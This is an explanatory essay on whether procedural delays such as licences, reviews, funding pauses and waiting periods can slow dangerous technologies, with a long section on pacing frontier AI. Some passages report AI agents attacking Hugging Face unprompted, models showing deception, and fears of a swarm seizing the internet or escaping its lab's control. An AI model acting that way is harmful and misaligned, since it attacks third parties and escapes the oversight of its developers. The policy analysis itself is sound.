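# Can licensing, review and other procedural delays slow a dangerous technology?

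## What procedural delay is and how it slows a technology

Procedural delay is the time that a required step adds to the development or use of a technology. The step can be a licence, a safety review, a lawsuit, a pause in funding or a fixed waiting period, and a developer who passes it can carry on. Governments have attached such steps to nuclear reactors, new drugs, modified crops, satellites and gas wells, mostly to catch hazards, with delay as a by-product. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time, has made delay a possible aim in itself. In 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "pacing" AI development, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. Pacing means slowing the improvement of frontier AI without halting it.

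A ban differs from procedural delay because it forbids an activity and offers no procedure for getting permission. A moratorium is a temporary stop that ends on a set date or when a condition is met. Procedural delay comes in five main forms.

- A licence is an official permission that a developer must hold before acting, such as the one a US utility needs to operate a nuclear reactor.
- A safety or environmental review is a study of likely harms that must come before a decision. In Los Angeles an environmental impact report adds 473 days to the approval of a large housing development, according to a research summary by the campaign group California YIMBY.
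- Litigation slows a project when a court orders a stop or when the threat of one makes developers cautious. In 1984 a US federal judge blocked a planned outdoor trial of genetically engineered bacteria because the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had not properly assessed its environmental effects.
- A funding pause is a funder's refusal to pay for a kind of work that stays legal with other money. The US government paused new funding in 2014 for experiments that could make influenza, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous.
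- A waiting period is a fixed time that must pass before anyone may use a finished product or AI model for a stated purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed one for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable AI models.

### How a procedure slows work

Some of the cleanest measurements of procedural delay come from housing construction, which is not a dangerous technology. In *How Costly Is Permitting in Housing Development?*, Soltas and Gruber (2026) studied building permits in Los Angeles County, where a standard 30-unit apartment block takes 4.2 years on average from permit application to completion, roughly twice as long as in Raleigh or Fort Worth. For the median project, 40 percent of the total time passes between buying the site and receiving the permit. In a five-year project, preparing the application takes about six months and the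 review takes another 18 months.

The length of a review queue depends on the reviewer's staffing as well as on the rules. In November 2026, about 400 onshore wind projects were waiting for the US Defense Department to act, and an assistant secretary told a federal court that the department did not have enough people to do the reviews (DiGangi, 2026, *Around 400 onshore wind projects await DOD action, official tells court*).

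Procedures also cost money, and land sales in Los Angeles show how much. A landowner there can obtain every permit for a building and then sell the land with "ready-to-issue" permits attached. Soltas and Gruber compared prices when the same parcels came up for sale with and without permits, and found that approval raised the price of vacant land by 50 percent, or about $48 per square foot. They split this premium into "pure wait", the cost of the time, and "capitalized hassle", the money and effort that go into getting the permit. At standard discount rates, waiting accounts for much of the premium. This distinction matters for slowing a rich developer, who can shorten a permit queue by paying for more consultants and better paperwork but can't shorten a fixed waiting period.

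Uncertainty about how long approval will take can also discourage investment. One housing project in Los Angeles can win approval in 2.6 years while a similar one takes 4.8 years or more, according to California YIMBY. An investor who cannot predict the wait has to plan for the longer one or put the money elsewhere. *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D* (Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) found that the time a manufacturer expects the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take affects which diseases the manufacturer develops drugs for. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) found that types of medical device for which the FDA had eased its rules saw more and better new technologies than types for which it had not, with the largest increase among small and inexperienced firms. Average waiting times leave out projects that were never started, so they understate the effect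 of a procedure.

Requirements can change while a developer waits. Wind turbines reach above 200 feet, into airspace that the US government controls, so even a wind farm on private land needs federal clearance. In August 2026 a judge found that the government's freeze on these clearances was probably illegal. The Justice Department replied in September that reviews had resumed but that every affected project would face a "new analytical methodology", according to Heatmap News' *Trump Keeps Wind Farms Waiting Despite Court Ruling* (2026). The department did not describe the new methodology, so a developer who had prepared an application for the old one no longer knew what the review required.

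The loss of skilled people may be the slowest damage to repair. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) covers laboratories that depend on the R01, the NIH's main research grant, and whose grants were eventually renewed. It compares those that received the money on time with those that received it more than 30 days late. In laboratories with a single R01, a late renewal raised by 3 percentage points, or about 40 percent, the chance that a staff member was no longer working in the United States. The effect lasted at least five years. About half of those no longer working in the United States seem to have left the country, and most of the whole group published less afterwards, so their research did not simply continue elsewhere.

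Tham and colleagues also found that laboratories with several R01s lost nobody during a funding gap, because they could pay salaries from another grant. Gaps of more than 90 days did no more harm than gaps of one to three months. This suggests that people leave mainly because their laboratory has no other funding, and that the length of the gap matters much less. A short pause could therefore do lasting harm to a small university laboratory and barely affect a well-funded company.

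### When a review has no deadline

A developer can appeal a refusal or redesign the project to meet the objection, but an unfinished review gives the developer no decision to appeal and no objection to address. Delay also lowers the present value of a project and can make it unprofitable. Suppose a plant costs $70 million up front and will be worth $100 million on the day it opens. With capital at 10 percent a year, the plant is worth about $83 million today if the review takes two years, and about $62 million if it takes five. The investment is worth making with a two-year review but not with a five-year one, even though no official has refused the project. If the review has no deadline, the investor cannot rule out a wait of five or even ten years.

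On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump ordered a stop to new federal approvals for US wind projects while agencies carried out a "Comprehensive Assessment". Although the order described the pause as temporary, it worked as a ban for developers who needed a permit in those months. Judge Patti Saris struck the pause down that December, writing that more than ten months had passed and no end to the assessment appeared "to be in sight". *States claim victory as Trump admin ends wind court fight* (Farah and Clark, 2026) reported that the agencies had never given a timeline. Federal law requires agencies to conclude the matters before them "within a reasonable time", and an indefinite halt broke that duty, according to KSL's *US judge rejects Trump administration's halt of wind energy permits*. The government dropped its appeal in June 2026.

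A legal deadline does not by itself prevent delay either. The airspace reviews had clear legal deadlines, and the judge in that case found that the Defense Department was missing them. The department cleared a first batch of projects, in Maine and South Dakota, only on 22 October 2026, according to WindAction's *Pentagon clears wind farms in permitting reform push*. Whether a missed deadline holds up a project depends on what happens by default when the reviewer has not finished in time, and for wind farms the default is that construction does not go ahead.

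A proposed US framework for frontier AI has the opposite default from wind permitting, where an understaffed reviewer holds up every project. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, would have to evaluate a model before release, but developers could release it anyway if CAISI did not finish in time. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that such a requirement binds only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Understaffing at CAISI would therefore weaken the requirement rather than hold up releases.

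### Local delay and net delay

"Delaying a technology" can mean delaying the first demonstration that it works, the first product that someone can buy or use, or its wide use. A procedure rarely delays all three. A funding pause affects demonstrations, whereas a requirement for a licence to sell affects products, after the laboratory work is over. US nuclear licensing mainly affected how many reactors utilities built and how fast, long after the first chain reaction in 1942. Which delay matters depends on when the danger arises. If an experiment could release a new pathogen, the danger begins in the laboratory and a rule about products comes too late. If the harm grows with every unit in service, slowing wide use may be enough.

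Delay to each of these dates can be measured locally or worldwide. Local delay is how much later a technology arrives in the place where the procedure applies. Net delay is how much later it first arrives anywhere in the world. The two differ because of rivals and because of displacement, which happens when a procedure causes work to move to another country, company, funder or method.

In the simplest case three numbers fix the net delay. A procedure holds up the leading developer by d months. The nearest rival is g months behind; from the leader's side, g is its lead. The rival also slips, by a share s of d, because it copies part of its work from the leader and now has less to copy. Without the procedure the technology would have arrived at month 0. With it, the leader arrives at month d and the rival at month g + s·d, and the world has the technology as soon as either does:

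Net delay = the smaller of d and g + s·d

Suppose a procedure delays the leader by 24 months and the rival is 8 months behind. If the rival isn't delayed at all (s = 0), the technology arrives 8 months later than it would have without the procedure. If the rival is delayed by half as much as the leader (s = 0.5), the technology arrives 8 + 12 = 20 months later.

| Share s | Leader arrives (month) | Rival arrives (month) | Net delay (months) | Who is first |
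|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 8 | 8 | Rival, by 16 months |
| 0.25 | 24 | 14 | 14 | Rival, by 10 months |
| 0.5 | 24 | 20 | 20 | Rival, by 4 months |
| 0.75 | 24 | 26 | 24 | Leader, by 2 months |

If a delay is shorter than the leader's lead over its rival, the leader still gets there first, and the technology arrives later worldwide by the full length of the delay. Once the delay exceeds g/(1 − s) months, where g is the lead in months and s is the number of months the rival slows for each month of local delay, the rival gets there first. Each extra month of local delay then adds only s months to the worldwide delay. With g = 8 and s = 0.5, the threshold is 16 months.

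Nobody has measured s for frontier AI. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), comes closest with a model of a leading country and a follower. The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, so copying slows as the follower catches up. The follower starts six months behind and gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The follower is delayed by half the length of the halt, so s is 0.5.

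That figure depends on the lead and the catch-up time, both of which Gan took from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The project put the lead at four to eight months. With catch-up still at 12 months, a four-month lead would imply an s of two thirds, and an eight-month lead an s of one third. The result also depends on how much the follower can do alone. When Gan gives it as much computing power as the leader, the follower catches up in 4.4 months.

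The formula includes only one rival, but a long delay may draw in new entrants who would otherwise have thought the race lost. It also holds the gap, g, fixed, though a leader's staff and investors may move to the rival and shorten it. Finally, it leaves out how a rival government might respond. That government might adopt the same procedure, which would raise s, or see an opening and spend more, which could push s below zero.

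It also leaves out overhang, the unused chips, ideas or money that pile up during a pause and make later progress faster. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes an AI scenario in which computing power doubles every six months whether or not a laboratory uses it for research. A laboratory that starts a year late can therefore keep to its original pace with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half. If it still uses half, it moves faster than it would have without the delay. By Gan's equations, a 12-month pause at the start of an 18-month period of development delays the final milestone by only about five months. A rule that limits research computing after the pause would preserve more of the delay.

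### The critical path and the counterfactual

Even the local delay d is often shorter than the procedure itself. Suppose a family replacing its kitchen orders cabinets that take ten weeks to arrive and applies the same day for a building permit that takes four. If the permit takes eight weeks instead, the kitchen is ready on the same day as before. If it takes twelve, the kitchen is two weeks late. The cabinets are on the critical path, the chain of steps that sets the finishing date. The permit has six weeks of slack, so a delay to it postpones the kitchen only by the amount that exceeds six weeks.

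In Los Angeles, waiting for permits holds up housing construction. Soltas and Gruber found that a developer who buys land with permits in hand saves about as much time as the permits took to obtain. A waiting period for AI holds up development less, because research continues with the previous model in the meantime, as Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence).

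A procedural delay is the difference between when something happened and when it would have happened without the procedure. The second date is a counterfactual, so it has to be estimated. Some of the 400 wind projects in the Defense Department's queue, for example, would have failed anyway for lack of a buyer or a grid connection, so counting all 400 as delayed would overstate the queue's effect. Soltas and Gruber compared thousands of building sites and estimated that having permits in hand raised the share of projects completed within four years from 35 percent to about 45 percent. Even with that many sites, their estimate of the effect on whether a project is ever finished changed with the characteristics they controlled for.

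The effect of procedural delay on a whole technology is hard to isolate because there is no sample of similar cases to compare. US nuclear power, for example, faced tighter licensing, rising costs and slowing demand for electricity in the same decade, and there is no otherwise identical case in which only the licensing changed. Estimating net delay requires two counterfactuals: how the leader would have progressed without the procedure, and how the rival would have progressed if the leader had not slowed. The second is usually harder to establish, because a rival's plans are often secret and its progress may depend on what the leader publishes.

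## The case for slowing a technology by procedure

Supporters of procedural delay usually begin by arguing that technologies are not inevitable. If a valuable technology would arrive on schedule whatever anyone did, a licence or a review could change only who built it. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues against this belief in inevitability. Katja Grace, who works at AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, had noticed that people who feared extinction from AI would spend more than a decade trying to design a safe superintelligence, yet dismissed slowing AI down as too ambitious.

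Grace replies that "restraint is not radical". She lists valuable technologies that people have slowed out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to offset warming). The FDA banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year. Countries have barely pursued the genetic modification of humans, even without an explicit agreement to hold back. Because the list mixes procedures with bans such as the strep A rule, it shows that societies can hold back a valuable technology, but not that a review or a licence is enough.

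Grace also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume, because small obstacles delay even technologies that nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. Nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial disease was killing some 300,000 Americans a year. Doubt about the law can also delay a technology. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

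Restraint is also easy to overlook, because a technology that nobody built leaves little behind. States have considered or begun between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, but people remember the programmes that produced bombs.

### Why people left valuable technologies alone

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to profit from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger studied geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws general conclusions from these three cases.

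The main argument for slowing a technology by procedure is that rules work best when a social norm supports them. If Pfizer had infected volunteers with covid in defiance of the FDA, it would have risked more than a fine. AI Impacts expects that the company would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived. Regulators also have reason to be slow, because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for failing to approve something good.

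Procedures that apply only to finished products can also delay later generations of a technology. Builders of nuclear plants would normally learn to make each new plant more cheaply than the last. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants being built, so builders had fewer chances to learn. Nuclear power stayed expensive, which gave utilities less reason to order more plants.

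AI Impacts seriously questions whether the companies in its own cases were really tempted to go ahead, since they may have given up much less than society did. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have gone to the public as better health, and Pfizer would not necessarily have earned more by selling its vaccine two months earlier. AI Impacts expects AI developers to keep more of the value they create, which would make them harder to restrain. Officials may also struggle to tell a data centre training an AI model from one updating a search engine. And if a single powerful model can endanger the whole world, a procedure that only reduces the number of models, as nuclear licensing reduced the number of reactors, won't be enough.

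### Four premises

These cases make restraint plausible. The argument for achieving it through procedure depends on four more premises, each of which can be checked against history.

1. Governments can adopt a procedure where they could not adopt a ban. A developer facing a review still hopes to pass, and people who want the technology can support a check on it. Technologies that some places delayed and others banned, such as fracking, test this premise.

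2. Small frictions add up. Grace complains that people treat a delay as worthless unless it lasts forever, and a rule as worthless unless it stops every dangerous project. She estimates that privacy and research-ethics rules made up more than half the effort of one of her own surveys. US nuclear power tests how much time such frictions can add. European biotechnology, encryption and satellites test how much of that time remains once work can move abroad.

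3. Officials can tighten or loosen a procedure as evidence arrives. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sees this as the advantage of pacing over a pause: a government can allow faster progress when it is comfortable with security and slow things down when it isn't. The pauses in gene splicing and pathogen research test whether governments do lift restrictions, and whether the research recovers.

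4. Somebody will use the time to make the technology safer. If nobody does, the delay only postpones the danger. The same research pauses test this premise, because it is possible to check what scientists and officials did while the work was stopped.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a procedure for frontier AI based on the third premise. AI companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, an independent auditor would check the figures, and a cap would limit the share used to make models more capable. The rest would go to serving customers and to safety research. Regulators could raise or lower the cap, whereas they could only choose when to end a pause. Leicht warns, however, that people still don't agree on what pacing would mean in practice, so supporters can promise benefits that no actual mechanism would deliver.

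### The case for pacing frontier AI

The frontier-lab employees' open letter of July 2026 warns that automated AI research could soon advance capabilities faster than people can understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. It asks for an international effort, supported by the US government, to build the tools for pacing AI development.

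According to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, 1,224 employees signed the letter, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The employees asked for preparation but not for a change in the current speed of development, so people with very different views could sign. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for doing so. His colleague Leo Gao believes that survival depends on a coordinated slowdown.

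This breadth is some evidence that procedure is easier to agree on than a halt, but the evidence is limited because the signatories accepted no delay or sacrifice. They were also a minority. On 28 July they made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff and 3 percent of OpenAI's, by a count that took company sizes from LinkedIn. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence development, objected to the wording. He argued that a phrase such as "emerging risks" could refer to today's security failures or to the end of humanity. People who disagree about which risks are meant will also disagree about how long a delay should last.

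In September, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), calling for pacing itself and not only the tools for it, though he rejected a halt. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. Early recursive self-improvement had been speeding up AI progress since the summer, and in July a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet.

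Much of Amodei's case depends on timing. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. Studying them to learn how to control later models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show deception and other failures that researchers need to understand. He argues that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could now greatly reduce the risk.

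The argument is persuasive for laboratory research on alignment, the work of making AI models reliably do what their developers intend, because a pause in 2023 would also have delayed the models worth studying. The argument is weaker for institutions, since governments could have begun training inspectors and negotiating with one another in 2023 without a 2026 model to examine. According to the July letter, the necessary tools still don't exist.

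Amodei's rivals at OpenAI have taken a similar position. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already written that no laboratory understood alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, according to *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026).

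Supporters of slowing AI disagree about how much time safety needs. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) replied that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the pause to seek an international agreement. Domestic rules might provide most of the time needed if Amodei's estimate is right, but can at best provide time for negotiation if Lifland's is.

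### Would a rival slow down too?

Any such negotiation has to overcome the fear that the other side will race ahead. Many people describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that it may be closer to a stag hunt, in which each side does best to cooperate if the other cooperates and to race if the other races.

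He imagines two countries. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if the first country builds superintelligence alone, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if both go slowly. Suppose the first country values a world that it leads at 100, a world that its rival leads at 40, a shared world at 70 and extinction at 0.

| | Chance of survival | Value of the surviving world | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
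| First country builds it first | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Rival builds it first | 0.4 | 40 | 16 |
| Both go slowly | 0.9 | 70 | 63 |

If the rival goes slowly, the first country does better to go slowly too, since 63 is more than 50. If the rival races, the first country would rather win than lose, since 50 is more than 16. Each side's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. A credible procedure at home could make cooperation more likely by showing that a country is willing to wait.

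The result depends on the numbers. If the first country values a shared world at less than about 56, racing is the better choice even when the rival waits. A government that sees no risk of extinction would compare 100 with 70 and race in every case. Carlsmith acknowledges that such a government might refuse even an agreement that slowed everyone. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation, because a government can already impose rules on every company within its borders.

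### Pacing for people who want fast progress

Venkatesh Rao's *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) addresses people who want AI to advance quickly. Rao adapts a military saying to make his case: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The original saying means that careful movement saves time by avoiding mistakes.

The history of nuclear power lends the idea some support. Chernobyl was a strong argument for better reactor design, but AI Impacts notes that much of the public took it as a reason to abolish nuclear power. Opponents still cite Fukushima. If a serious accident would turn the public against AI, a delay that prevented the accident could leave AI further advanced ten years later. Rao's case therefore also depends on somebody using the delay to prevent such an accident.

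### The companies' interest in pacing

The most prominent supporters of pacing sell AI models, and several commentators doubt their motives. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) observed in June that a pause is convenient for a company whose competitors stop developing while its own revenue continues. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, allows that the call for pacing may be sincere but thinks it would also be strategically useful to the leading laboratories. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that a costly race to build the most capable model may be a poor sales pitch.

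Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on 30 November, when the company announced a 14-day waiting period and a delay to its next model. The rise suggests that investors did not expect these steps to cost the company much, though one morning's trading is little evidence of Amodei's motives.

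The companies had not visibly slowed down at first, either. In September, rahulxyz (2026) pointed out in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* that they had kept releasing stronger models after endorsing pacing. Anthropic's November delay of at least six weeks was a first concrete step.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry design its own restraints. He argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone Anthropic's stock market flotation.

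Karpf focuses on the plan to put outside evaluators inside AI companies, which Amodei compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have influence because the government requires their presence and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator invited by a company has no such power. Pay is also a problem. If the evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's engineers, the money will probably come from Anthropic's investors. If they earn a fifth as much, many will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the company collapsed.

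Amodei wants governments to require the other frontier companies to accept embedded evaluators, and his November essay outlines legislation, so his plan does not rest on voluntary promises alone. Legislation would not by itself remove Karpf's worry about pay and independence. The evaluators would need funding that the companies do not control and a regulator able to punish a company that ignored their findings.

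## Three cases against it: work moves, benefits are lost, the time is too short

Critics object to procedural delay for opposite reasons. Some think slowing AI would do harm, because careless developers would take the lead or the world would lose cures and wealth. Others think AI is so dangerous that reviews and waiting periods are far too weak, and they want a binding international halt. A procedure that added several years would alarm the first group and partly satisfy the second.

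### Careful developers slow down and careless ones don't

*AI pause will likely backfire* (Belrose, 2023) is an early and detailed version of the displacement argument. The AI researcher Nora Belrose wrote it when GPT-4 was OpenAI's best model and campaigners wanted a pause on anything stronger. She asked readers to judge the pause that governments would actually adopt, rather than an ideal one covering every country able to build powerful AI. She expected major countries to be left out, because any government could gain money and military power by refusing to sign, or by signing and cheating.

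Belrose thought the researchers who cared least about safety would then join laboratories in countries without a pause, and that remote work might let them do so without leaving home. Belrose also expected illegal laboratories to use computing power abroad, and governments outside the pause to try to attract investment while their rivals paused. Companies that stayed and obeyed the law would look for loopholes, such as building a model small enough to escape the rule and using it more efficiently.

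She also thought a pause would be hard to end gradually. As other countries caught up, pressure to lift it would grow, and governments might lift it all at once. The computing power a dollar buys doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. Developers could use all of that extra computing power as soon as the pause ended, and AI might advance in a sudden jump. Belrose considered a jump much more dangerous than steady progress because people would have little time to notice and correct mistakes.

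Her remaining objection was that safety researchers need strong models to test their ideas on. Before GPT-3 in 2020, they had nothing like a general AI to study, and Belrose thought their theories had achieved very little. In 2023 Amodei opposed a pause for a similar reason, but he thinks it no longer applies. Belrose was also confident about alignment, and put the risk of an existential catastrophe from its failure at 1 to 2 percent. That confidence is harder to share now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face.

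David Manheim, who took part in the same debate, commented on Belrose's essay that she was attacking a temporary, local pause that hardly anyone proposed. He wanted governments to start monitoring computing power and enforcing existing laws straight away, as steps towards an international agreement. Belrose replied that calling a pause a stopgap did not guarantee that a global agreement would follow. Manheim did agree with her in opposing a halt by a single company or country, which he wrote would probably favour the least responsible developers.

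By late 2026 the dispute had narrowed to whether safety-minded companies should stop by themselves. Scott Alexander (2026) argues that they should not in *Against SURA* (short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"). He would prefer a global pause lasting decades. If that fails, he wants the most careful companies to be in front, and to stop together at the last moment before superintelligence. They could then use their lead for alignment research on the most advanced models available, until the next company was about to overtake them. A company can use a six-month lead only once. If it stops today, it spends those months studying weaker models and has no lead left when the danger is greatest.

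Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, makes the commercial version of this argument. Monitoring a model closely during training costs money, and so does delaying when something looks risky, so a company can afford these precautions only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused, trailing companies would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker is much less worried than Alexander and sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of the company.

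Irving (2026), one of Alexander's opponents, proposes a conditional pause in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*: a company would stop training stronger models, invite others to follow and start again if they didn't. It would keep its staff and its income by moving its researchers to alignment and existing products, so the most it could lose is the time the trial takes. Irving admits that the company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals were really following, and that companies seldom act on such evidence.

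Work moving to competitors is a serious problem when a company delays on its own, but less of one when a law binds every company in the country. If all US developers have to wait 60 days, only foreign companies can use the time to catch up with the leader. But if the rule applies only above some level of capability, trailing US developers can also catch up until they reach that level.

### Delay withholds benefits, and a pause may never end

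The FDA's long ban on strep A vaccine trials held back work on one disease. If superintelligence could speed up every branch of medicine at once, delaying it would do far more harm. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent one in ten of those deaths, each year of delay would mean six million preventable deaths, not counting any loss of wealth.

That calculation assumes that the benefits eventually arrive. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that a pause could lose them for good. The essay was posted on LessWrong, a forum where much of the debate about AI risk takes place. It reverses the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction. wolajacy claims that "if no one builds it, everyone dies", and that never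 developing superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction.

In this argument, AI progress comes from long-run improvements in chips and from investors' growing spending on them. According to wolajacy, progress looks exponential mainly because of the spending, and the pattern disappears after adjusting for the amount invested. Chips would keep improving during a pause, but investment depends on debt prices and the mood of the market, so investors who were scared off might not return. wolajacy concludes that "a pause probably equals an AI winter", a period when AI funding falls sharply.

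This argument is more convincing when applied to a complete halt than to a procedure. A company in a 14-day waiting period goes on selling its existing models, and Anthropic's shares rose on the morning it announced such a period. A review with no deadline could frighten investors more. The argument is also hard to reconcile with Belrose's, since she feared that AI would advance suddenly after a pause and wolajacy fears that it would barely advance. Cheap chips are not enough for a sudden advance, because somebody still has to pay for the data centres. Which danger is greater depends on whether investors wait for the pause to end or take their money elsewhere.

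Katja Grace, who published a case for slowing AI in 2022, thinks the fear that AI development, once stopped, would never restart is misplaced. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she compares it to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it. She also objects that rushing ahead to avoid a permanent stop assumes people today will choose better than people later.

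Grace is probably right that demand would survive a pause, but demand does not always bring a technology back quickly, as the thirty years without strep A vaccine trials show. Belrose expected the decision to lift an AI pause to become a culture-war issue with little connection to the state of safety research. A fixed end date would avoid some of this, because supporters of the pause would have to win a new vote to extend it. A pause that lasts until researchers have solved alignment would still need a decision to lift it.

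### Only a binding halt gives enough time

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that pacing is far too gentle. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he advises stopping the car. When Amodei first called for pacing, Häggström took him to mean slowing to about 50 km/h. After Anthropic announced its 14-day waiting period, he revised the figure to 85.

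He supports this with a simple calculation. Suppose that, once recursive self-improvement takes off, Anthropic trains six more generations of its Claude models before it loses the ability to stop its own AI. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. Even that total assumes that no progress happens during the waits and that nothing builds up during them to speed progress afterwards. Amodei's proposed legal requirement of 60 to 90 days would give 360 to 540 days on the same assumptions.

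Anthropic has not adopted the longer wait on its own. Häggström thinks it should do so without a guarantee that its competitors will follow, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome. He and Alexander both want development to stop, but they disagree about whether one company's stopping makes a general halt more likely or only removes a careful company from the race.

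The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has drafted the kind of treaty that a general halt would need. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) accept that work moves and conclude that the rules must apply everywhere. They estimate that a US pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint US-Chinese pause would probably gain a couple of years before somebody else did.

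They also doubt that licensing could work. They argue that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI with human values, so a licensing office would have no reliable test for deciding which superintelligent systems to approve. This objection is deeper than Häggström's complaint about the number of days, since it would apply even to a very slow office.

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council, which could later admit other powerful states. They would offer other countries security and access to AI infrastructure for joining, and would pressure reluctant governments with sanctions. In the limits below, "operations" are the arithmetic steps a computer performs while training a model, and an H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia.

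| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed freely |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 H100s in one place | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

The upper limit on training is low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many operations to train as the limit allows. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip rule would apply to university laboratories and small companies. People could still use existing models, and the coalition would allow specialised AI such as self-driving cars. The draft also requires approval for medium-sized training, which is a form of licence, so MIRI relies on procedure for weaker models while rejecting it for the most capable ones.

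A limit on operations would not be effective for long by itself. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would therefore fit under the limit in about two years. A single invention can bring a similar reduction at once, as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, did when it cut the requirement about sevenfold. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, although Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

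Enforcement would begin with finding the world's AI chips. Governments would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, inspections and intelligence work, and would track new chips from the few factories that make them. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring on them. Checking the research rules would mean interviewing scientists and protecting whistleblowers, which MIRI thinks is manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. If a country openly broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then escalate.

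The agreement is a moratorium because it has conditions for ending, but it could last for decades. One possible condition is a record of solving alignment problems over many years. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. They also want the halt to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires far more intrusive inspection.

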